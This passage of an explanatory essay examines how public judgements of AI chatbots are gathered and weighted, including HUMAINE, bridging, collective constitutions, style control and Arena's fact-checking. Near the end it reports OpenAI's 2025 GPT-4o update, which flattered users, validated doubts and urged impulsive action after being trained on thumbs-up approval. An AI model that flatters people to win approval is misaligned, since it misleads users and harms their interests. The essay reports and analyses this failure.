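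Volunteers' reports can still be useful. Jessica Dai, who organised a conference at Berkeley on public feedback about AI, argues that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, and that decision makers seldom listen. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a wide gap in beliefs and priorities between AI insiders and everyone else. A volunteer who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice has found a real problem, however unusual that volunteer may be. A representative sample is necessary for claims about how many people have the problem, or which model most people prefer.

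### Quotas and reweighting

Evaluators who know something about their participants can bring a sample closer to the target population in two ways. They can set quotas, deciding before they start how many people to recruit from each group. Or they can use post-stratification, reweighting the answers afterwards so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

Suppose 4,000 people compare models A and B in a country where half the adults are under 45. Younger people are keener to take part:

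| Age group | Participants | Share of population | Prefer A | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 3,200 | 50% | 60% | 0.625 |
| 45 and over | 800 | 50% | 35% | 2.5 |

A simple count gives A 1,920 votes from the younger group and 280 from the older one, which is 2,200 out of 4,000, or 55%. But each group is half of the population, so each should contribute half of the result. A's share is then the average of 60% and 35%, which is 47.5%, so B wins. Each weight in the last column is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. An older participant's vote counts four times as much as a younger one's, which increases the margin of error from about 1.5 to 1.9 points.

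The winner changed only because the two age groups disagreed. If both had preferred A 55% of the time, reweighting would have made no difference. Whether a representative panel is worth its cost therefore depends on how much the groups' preferences differ.

### HUMAINE, a panel in two countries

The largest published attempt to measure those differences is HUMAINE, a ranking from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they reveal things open arenas miss.

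The researchers defined 22 overlapping groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, 12 in Britain and 10 in the United States. One person could be in the 18–34, Hispanic and Democratic groups at once. The researchers recruited similar numbers for each group so that small groups would have enough data, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group.

Participants chose their own topic and exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models, which both received the same messages. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, which covered overall preference, task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety.

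Running 22 separate rankings would have wasted data, because groups mostly agree about which models are good. The researchers instead fitted one hierarchical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which each AI model has a general strength plus a small adjustment for each group. For a given participant, model A's advantage over model B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_A - u_B)$$

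The θ terms are the general strengths. The term u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for that participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and u_B is the same sum for B. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of three adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^η, a constant reflecting how often people declare ties, and e^−η, respectively.

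The researchers estimated all the adjustments together, starting from the assumption that they are small. With this approach, called partial pooling, the adjustment for a group with few votes stays near zero unless the evidence for a difference is strong. To get the public ranking, they averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population, and added the result to the general strengths. This is post-stratification applied to the estimated scores, and it corrects for the deliberate over-recruitment of small groups.

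Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's place within each group was from its overall place. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The clearest example was Mistral's Magistral Medium. In the United States it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as participants' age increased, and it led among older participants in both countries.

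Some of these shifts must be due to chance. With 28 models and around 2,000 comparisons per group, each model appears roughly 130 to 190 times in a group, which alone would give a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Pooling reduces this margin, but closely matched models can still easily swap places. Noise affects all three characteristics, however, so it doesn't readily explain why models moved about twice as far between age groups as between ethnic or political groups. The age effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain and the models tested date from 2025.

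Older participants were also slightly more likely to call the overall result a tie (12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group). The type of question made a much bigger difference, with ties in 10% of overall judgements but 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. The researchers suggest either that the models were equally safe or that ordinary conversations seldom test safety.

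Recruiting different people also changed the prompts. A language model sorted HUMAINE's conversations by subject, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Programming, a separate category, wasn't among the top five, whereas coding made up about a quarter of Arena's prompts at around the same time. If HUMAINE and Arena rank two models differently, the cause could be the voters, their questions, or the longer conversations HUMAINE required.

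### Do personal characteristics predict votes?

Separating the effects of people and prompts requires a direct test, and Scale AI has run one for occupation. The company, which sells data for training AI models, launched a rival to Arena in September 2025 with separate rankings by region, profession and age group. Its voters are unpaid and come from more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). They are Scale's own contributors, who get free use of leading models and are occasionally asked to compare two answers. They are also self-selected, but Scale knows their jobs from their CVs.

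Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, sorted these contributors into 12 professions and analysed 108,176 battles. Knowing a voter's profession helped to predict the vote, even after the researchers allowed for the topic of the prompt, so lawyers and engineers don't differ only because they ask about different things. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

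The size of the effect is harder to judge, because a test on so many battles can detect tiny differences. Chance alone would produce a test statistic of around 209, and Gu and colleagues got 393, or 305 after allowing for topic. A rough calculation from those figures suggests profession typically shifts a model's chance of winning by about two percentage points, or about one and a half among people asking about the same broad topic. A shift of two percentage points is small when choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but near the top of Arena's ranking it equals about 14 points on Arena's scale, or four or five places.

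Even that may be too high. An ordinary test of this kind treats each vote as independent, so if a few lawyers with unusual tastes cast many votes, their tastes could be mistaken for an effect of being a lawyer. Broad topics can also hide differences in the questions people ask. When medical professionals asked about medicine, 61% of their prompts were highly difficult by Scale's measure. They asked about surgery and the treatment of serious psychiatric disorders, while the general public asked more about exercise, sleep and skin conditions.

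Arena bases its occupational rankings on prompts associated with an occupation, so a law student's question about a contract could count in the legal ranking alongside a court judge's. The ranking is useful for finding models that do well on legal questions, but it doesn't show which answers lawyers prefer.

There is also evidence that a crowd can change without changing the ranking. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked votes on fixed pairs of models during 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and in the full voting log, newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier arrivals had been. Yet when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. All these voters were volunteers on the same site, so this is weaker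 evidence that non-volunteers would agree with them.

### What reweighting can't fix

Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who didn't. In the example with 4,000 participants, suppose that most people over 45 would never join an online panel, and that these people, unlike the older participants, prefer model A 55% of the time. Model A's true share of the public's preferences would then be about 57%. The simple count of 55% was close to this, and reweighting moved the estimate much further away, to 47.5%.

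The vaccine surveys show how much an unmeasured difference can matter. Household Pulse weighted its answers by age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the smaller Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and sex, much as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the smaller survey's advantage came from recruiting people at random addresses and lending tablets to those without internet access.

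HUMAINE's participants, by contrast, had already signed up to do online studies. Its reweighting covers age, ethnicity and politics but not sex, education, income or experience with AI. Experience with AI could plausibly affect both a person's interest in the study and which answers they prefer. HUMAINE's participants are more representative than an open arena's on the characteristics it measured, but it is an assumption that their opinions of AI models are more representative too.

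Adding more characteristics would help with this, but it creates groups too small to measure reliably. HUMAINE's three characteristics already produce 96 combinations across the two countries, and 47% of them had fewer than 100 observations. Black supporters of the Reform UK party provided only 26, which gives their win rates a margin of error of about 19 points.

Petrova and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the adjustments simply add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Conservative as on a Green. They tested this assumption on how often people declared ties. It worked well for age and politics among Americans, where combinations of the two explained only 7% of the variation between groups. In Britain, combinations of politics and ethnicity explained about half, though sparse data may have inflated that figure. The test does not show whether the assumption holds for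 people's preferences between models, which the ranking depends on.

Weighting cannot represent a country with no participants. HUMAINE covered only two wealthy, mostly English-speaking countries, which the researchers attributed to their budget and the availability of census data. An earlier project, PRISM, led by Hannah Rose Kirk at the University of Oxford and published in 2024, collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. PRISM linked each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, and its recruits included samples in Britain and the United States that matched the census.

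PRISM let researchers study how people from many backgrounds respond to the same set of models, but it was too small to rank the models country by country. It averaged 20 participants per country, and fewer outside Britain and the United States. If 20 people each cast one vote between two models, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. A ranking for AI users in Nigeria or Indonesia would take thousands of local participants, as well as reliable population figures to weight them by.

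## Whose judgement should count when people disagree?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rents. The question has no agreed correct answer, and even a perfectly representative sample of the city's adults would disagree about which reply was best. Collecting more votes would measure that disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

Evaluators need to separate this kind of disagreement from error. A rater who misreads a reply, clicks the wrong button or believes a false claim has made an error, and would probably change the verdict after noticing it. Random errors mostly cancel out when an evaluator averages many ratings. But two people can understand both replies and still want different things from a chatbot, and averaging their votes may produce a winner that suits neither.

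If reply A beats reply B by 60% to 40%, voters may have firm but different preferences, or each voter may be inconsistent. Repeat votes would help distinguish these explanations. If every voter picks A at random 60% of the time, someone who judged the pair twice would give the same verdict only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the split comes from firm preferences, everyone would repeat their first verdict. Arena's voters rarely judge the same two replies twice, so its results don't show how much of a 60–40 split is disagreement.

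### Two publics with the same ranking

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which this ambiguity hides a serious problem. Two different publics rank six models, a to f. In the polarised public, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The mixed public consists of ten equally large groups, each with a different ranking, but everyone puts model f fourth.

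| Favourite model | Polarised public | Mixed public |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 50% |
| b | 0% | 30% |
| c | 0% | 20% |
| d or e | 0% | 0% |
| f | 40% | 0% |

In both publics, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the two publics give the same results for all 15 pairs. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f in both cases. Model f comes last in both rankings, although it is the favourite of 40% of one public and of nobody in the other.

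Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the mixed public finds their favourite, but 40% of the polarised public find only the three models they like least.

The polarised and mixed publics produce the same vote totals, so no formula that uses only the totals can tell them apart. They differ in which preferences the same person holds. In the polarised public, everyone who prefers b to a also prefers f to e, while in the mixed public only a quarter of those who prefer b to a do. An evaluator can see this only by linking several votes to the same person.

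### Making room for large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability, which comes from research on electing committees. The top k models in a ranking are locally stable if no more than 1/k of the people prefer the same outside model to all of them. For a top three, the limit is one third.

The list a, b, c fails this test in the polarised public, because 40% of people prefer f to all three. Moving f into third place fixes this. Models a and b can stay in the first two places, because the limit for a top two is one half and the minority is only 40%. A bigger minority has a claim to a place earlier in the ranking, and a group of 21% would have a claim by fifth place. The groups don't have to be defined in advance by age, party or anything else.

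The researchers' method builds such a list in rounds. In each round, it picks models that suit many of the people whom earlier picks served badly, so a group that loses at the start has more influence later.

The method needs much more from each voter than an arena usually gets. For a top-k list, the number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to k, and the site has to choose each pair based on that person's earlier votes. In Arena's early data, the average user cast fewer than three votes. The method also can't run on the votes Arena has already collected, and it assumes that each person has one consistent order of preference, whatever the prompt.

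Its mathematical guarantee is also weak. The proof limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/k, instead of 1/k, for a single list of k items, and to about 64/k for a ranking that has to work at every length. For a top-ten list, 16/k is 160%, so the limit excludes no possible outcome.

In simulations, the method did much better than its guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues created artificial voters from Arena's data on 20 leading models, with one cluster for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When voters within each cluster largely agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the stability rule for the top four and the top five, while the new rankings never broke it. When tastes within each cluster varied a lot, the Bradley–Terry ranking also satisfied it, because no large group wanted the same excluded model. The clusters represent differences between tasks such as coding and writing, so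 the simulation doesn't show how often moral or political minorities lose out.

### Four ways to count the same votes

Local stability suits a ranking because a list can include several models. But a developer choosing one default reply to the question about rents can't give every large group its own reply. Suppose 60 homeowners and 40 renters each say whether they approve of each of three replies. Reply A argues against a rent cap, reply B sets out the case for each side, and reply C argues for a cap.

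| Reply | Homeowners who approve (of 60) | Renters who approve (of 40) | Overall approval | Approval on a jury of 3 homeowners and 9 renters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 4 | 61% | 31% | 0.095 |
| B | 33 | 22 | 55% | 55% | 0.303 |
| C | 3 | 36 | 39% | 69% | 0.045 |

Reply A wins on **overall approval**. This method counts every person equally, which is the usual argument for majorities and averages. But homeowners outnumber renters, so they will win on any question that divides the two groups this sharply.

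**Separate scores** for each group rank reply A first among homeowners and reply C first among renters. They preserve the most information, and a developer that adapts its chatbot to each user could use both results. But they don't show which reply to use as a single default for everyone, and somebody still has to decide which groups to report, since scores by age might show no disagreement.

**A chosen jury** picks reply C here, because the evaluator decided that renters have the most at stake and gave them nine of the twelve seats. If the seats were split six and six, reply B would win. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues implemented this idea in software, using a method called jury learning. It predicts how each rater would judge an online comment and lets the operator choose the mix of raters on the jury. When people who work with such systems selected their own juries, 14% of the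 verdicts changed. A jury makes the choice of judges visible, and it gives whoever selects the jurors a great deal of power.

**Bridging** picks reply B because it rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The score in the table multiplies the two groups' approval rates, so B gets 0.55 × 0.55 and A gets 0.95 × 0.10. A reply needs approval from both groups to score well, however large either group is.

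Bridging can favour replies that say little. A fourth reply saying only that housing is complicated might win 70% approval from both groups, and its score of 0.49 would beat the other three. Multiplying also makes the score depend on how many groups the evaluator divides people into, since 80% approval in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four. The rule is also a poor way to settle facts. If 90% of one group and 20% of another accept a true statement, it scores only 0.18 because many in the second group are wrong, and a chatbot shouldn't drop the statement for that reason.

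### Bridging in practice

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write short notes under misleading posts and rate each other's notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, explains that the software uses people's past ratings to find notes that appeal to both sides of a political disagreement. It predicts each rating with a formula:

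$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

The term μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generous the rater is in general. The software estimates the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n, from the pattern of ratings. Their product is large when a rater likes a note because it suits their side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and it must reach 0.40 before X shows the note.

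Suppose 90 of 100 raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of 1, and the other ten have a viewpoint of −1. Let μ and i_u add up to 0.2. All 90 in the large camp rate a partisan note helpful (a rating of 1), and all ten in the small camp rate it unhelpful (0). The formula fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and an appeal of 0.3. Another note gets helpful ratings from 80% of each camp, which gives it no slant and an appeal of 0.6. Until February 2022 X used a majority rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. It would have shown the partisan note and rejected the other. Bridging reverses both decisions. (The real software also penalises extreme values, which this sketch leaves out.)

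*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the change. Ratings became less partisan, with a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But contributors also became harsher, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%, and fewer notes got a verdict of any kind. Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of later notes a higher average score than earlier ones (28.8 against 15.5), but with 160 notes in total, the difference could easily be chance. Other causes are also possible, since X's contributors and the news were changing too.

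X's main model places all disagreement on a single axis. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this "to avoid overfitting", meaning that a more complex model might fit noise rather than real divisions. A single axis may capture American party politics well enough, but questions about religion or parenting can divide people who vote the same way. When they do, agreement between left and right is weaker evidence of broad approval.

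*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Because both parties agreed, simple partisan resentment is an unlikely explanation. However, the study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts favour one side.

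A reply that seems to have no slant, such as a refusal to answer, may still satisfy nobody. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) therefore defines neutrality as approval from people on opposite sides of an issue, whatever their party. Measuring this requires people from both sides to judge the same replies, which ruled out the older PRISM dataset because each participant wrote their own prompts.

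### What developers have asked the public

The largest exercise in collecting moral judgements for machines was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, so a global average would have hidden a large disagreement.

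In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people to propose general rules for a chatbot instead of judging particular cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that the chatbot's training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

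The organisers selected rules with the multiplied bridging score from the rent example. Software first sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A rule needed a score of about 0.72, which it would get with 85% support in both groups. Most proposals weren't very divisive, and the median score was 0.70. The team based the cut-off on the number of ideas it wanted rather than on public opinion. It wanted 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, the written principles the company used to train its Claude models.

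About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang, Liao and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to opinion-poll questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers attributed this to the model declining more often to give an opinion, which is consistent with the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

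OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

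That 80% partly reflects how the ranking model interpreted the rules. Its earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

Its successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made that disagreement visible by having the same participants rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and letting them add their own. The dataset covers 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues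 acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

The researchers checked the criteria with 982 people, including 297 newcomers, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, but the scores ordered pairs of replies the same way as the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, including their errors, so a score can describe a crowd's preferences fairly well and still be a poor guide to what any one member wants. The researchers concluded that a low score isn't always the model's fault, because people may not agree on what it should aim for.

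### Preferences that nobody can vote for

All of these methods depend on which replies people can choose from. Some people who ask a chatbot for comfort after a death want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both replies on offer are secular, a participant who wants a religious one can't express that preference by voting.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between four replies to everyday prompts. Three of the replies were written to express contrasting values or a balance between them. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies clustered around secular values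 and individual self-expression. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range that the models covered.

When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included at least one reply reflecting traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used that technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how people disagree about the same replies.

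The finding also applies to arenas. If every leading model avoids a certain kind of answer, people who want it can only choose the answer they dislike less, and the ranking will look the same whether they are 2% of the public or half of it.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tried to cover more countries without recruiting people to judge replies. It took answers to existing national surveys of values from 100 people in each of 20 countries, and used language models to turn them into about 500,000 artificial choices between a preferred and a rejected reply. In a test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged replies from models trained on this data to be more typical of their country's values than replies from the comparison models. But the survey respondents never saw any of the replies, and their values may not predict which ones they would prefer. For example, someone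 who thinks children should learn obedience may not want a chatbot to recommend it to other parents.

### Does public approval make an answer right?

At present, developers decide how a chatbot responds to a question about abortion or immigration. Andrew Hall, a political scientist who worked on the study of perceived slant, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that tech executives will keep setting the models' political direction until better tools exist. Public judgement offers a check on that power. Huang, Liao and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to program in the one true moral theory. People who dislike a particular rule may still accept it if they had an equal say in choosing it.

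A popular answer can be wrong. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to save the young, but a German government commission had concluded in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age. Forty million decisions don't refute the commission, because its argument was about the equal worth of each person, not what most people prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers collectively written constitutions more democratic but also a kind of majority rule. The bridging score in Anthropic's exercise partly addresses the problem of majority rule, since neither opinion group could impose a rule alone, but it gives less protection to a small religious minority whose members are spread across both groups.

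Brief votes also differ from considered judgements. Citizens' assemblies give people time to hear evidence and argue with each other before they decide. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could respond to each other only by voting and proposing new rules. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged replies in isolation and might, for example, approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence. More deliberation would help, but it takes far more of each person's time, so an assembly usually includes fewer people and covers fewer questions than a survey.

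These objections are strong against anyone who treats approval as proof that a reply is morally correct, but weaker against the claim that the public should have a say in defaults. Executives and ethicists also disagree about morality, and a chatbot's users chose neither group. But the democratic argument requires the public to have real influence. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) attributes the legitimacy of Community Notes to its raters, who decide which notes appear. Participants in the developers' exercises had no such power. OpenAI reviewed proposed changes internally, adopted some, and said that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed.

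Anthropic's exercise produced 95 ideas from the public. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from that research, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Adopting all of the ideas would still have reflected only Americans' views. Mushkani's index of public participation gives half credit to a consultation confined to one country.

Some disagreements don't have to be settled the same way for everyone. A developer can let users choose a religious or a secular tone, and OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. This approach works well when a reply mainly affects the person who asked for it. In one CoVal prompt, however, a manager wants help to avoid hiring women. The approach works badly there because the applicants have the most to lose and no part in the conversation.

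## Can ordinary users see what they are asked to judge?

People who agree on what makes a good reply can still vote for a bad one because they can't see everything wrong with it. For example, the visitor who wanted a firm but polite letter about a broken boiler might be shown two versions. One is short and correct. The other is longer, sounds as if a lawyer wrote it, and cites a housing law that doesn't exist. The visitor reads both carefully and honestly prefers the second, and a perfectly representative sample of tenants might well do the same.

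Voters can easily tell whether a reply is clear, has a tone that suits them and does what they asked. They have much more difficulty telling whether a law exists, whether a program is secure, or whether an AI agent really ran the tests it reported. This may be one reason HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of their judgements about trust, ethics and safety.

### What voters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo asked crowd workers to rate answers overall and to mark particular kinds of error. The overall ratings reflected most kinds reasonably well but gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers then had models write more or less assertively. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in the assertive answers, and the researchers' own checks showed that they were missing more of them. A confident tone seems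 to have made mistakes harder to notice. The models in that study are long out of date, but the weakness was in the raters, so it may also affect ratings of newer models.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) tested crowd workers, experts and AI judges on deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Replacing the single verdict with separate scores for accuracy and other qualities significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowd's. That makes sense, because someone who doesn't notice that a letter cites an invented law will also give it a good mark for accuracy.

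Cheerful replies also tend to win more votes. In 2025 Arena had an AI model label the tone of replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points on Arena's scale. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies narrowly beat them (54%), probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it won't. These figures don't prove that tone caused the wins, since the more cheerful models may also have been better in other ways.

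### Correcting the score for style

In August 2024 OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on the arena and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether presentation was the reason. Their method, called style control, adds a term for each feature of style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only feature, it becomes

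$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma x)}} \qquad x = \frac{\text{length of A} - \text{length of B}}{\text{length of A} + \text{length of B}}$$

As before, θ_A and θ_B are the two models' strengths. The new term x is the difference in length between the two answers as a share of their total length, so 20 extra words matter much more when the answers are short. The coefficient γ measures how strongly length sways voters. The software estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes.

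Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes twice as much. Then x is one third. If γ is 0.75, A wins 56% of the battles. The ordinary formula would give A a lead of about 43 points, whereas style control attributes that lead to length and scores the models as equal.

The calculation can separate a model's strength from the length of its replies because lengths vary. Model A sometimes writes less than its opponent, and if it wins less often in those battles, length probably explains part of its success. If every reply from A were exactly twice as long as its rival's, the votes couldn't show whether people preferred A's replies for their quality or their length.

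Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length mattered by far the most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama model rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. When Arena later controlled for emojis and tone as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped, and Claude 3.7, whose style is more subdued, rose.

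Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for loading time. Voters may rate an answer lower because they had to wait for it, even though speed isn't part of its content.

### Does good presentation deserve credit?

One objection to style control is that presentation is part of quality. A numbered list helps someone bleed a radiator, and a model is more useful if it uses lists where they help. Arena accepts this, and wrote in its later work on factual accuracy that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do".

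Li and colleagues also pointed out that an answer to a reasoning problem may be longer because it works through the steps, and that those steps may make it more likely to be right. Style control would then count some of the benefit of careful reasoning as a preference for length. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content fixed could separate the two, which the researchers said they hoped to run.

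The correction also uses one average value of γ for every prompt in a ranking, although people want a longer answer when they ask for a detailed travel plan than when they ask for a phone number. Models that write long answers only when the length helps therefore get less credit than they deserve.

Arena publishes scores with and without the correction. Whether the correction is fair depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to will experience its style every day, so the uncorrected score is the better guide. The corrected score is better for a company that will instruct the model to answer in three plain sentences, because the formatting that won votes won't appear in its product.

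A stronger criticism is that style control doesn't detect errors. It lowers the scores of models that write long, attractive answers, whether true or false, and a model that writes short, plain falsehoods gains from it. In the boiler example, style control would reduce the longer letter's advantage just as much if the law in that letter were real.

### When users liked a flattering model

Flattery is harder to correct for than length, because users may like it in each conversation but be worse off over time. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

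During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for the kind of replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that this new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that the update was good, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win the same kind of approval.

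OpenAI's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their objections were vague and mostly about tone, and none of them identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed a positive test result against a few people's unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

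The case doesn't show that experts are right whenever they disagree with users. These testers worked for OpenAI and judged the model against the company's own rules, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much users had liked the update. User feedback also helped alert the company to the problem after release. People may enjoy one flattering reply but become uncomfortable once they notice the pattern. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

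An arena has the same weakness, because users vote within minutes. The tenant may vote for a reply that tells them to stop paying rent and praises their courage for considering it, because the eviction notice won't arrive until weeks later. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like those its testers raised, even when A/B tests look good.

### Checking the facts behind the votes

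Arena's factuality ranking, from July 2026, checks answers for errors instead of correcting for features that might hide errors. Software samples real battles at random, splits each reply into individual claims, and keeps only the objective claims that can be checked on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts those estimates using a set of claims it has already verified. The reply with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

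Suppose the long letter about the boiler makes four claims, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.25, the last for the invented law. Its average is 0.75, so it scores lower than the short letter, which makes one claim with a probability of 0.95. But ten more true statements with probabilities of 0.95 would raise the long letter's average to about 0.89, with the invented law still in it. An average lets harmless facts offset a serious error, and it gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine.

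| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per reply | 5 | nearly 10 |
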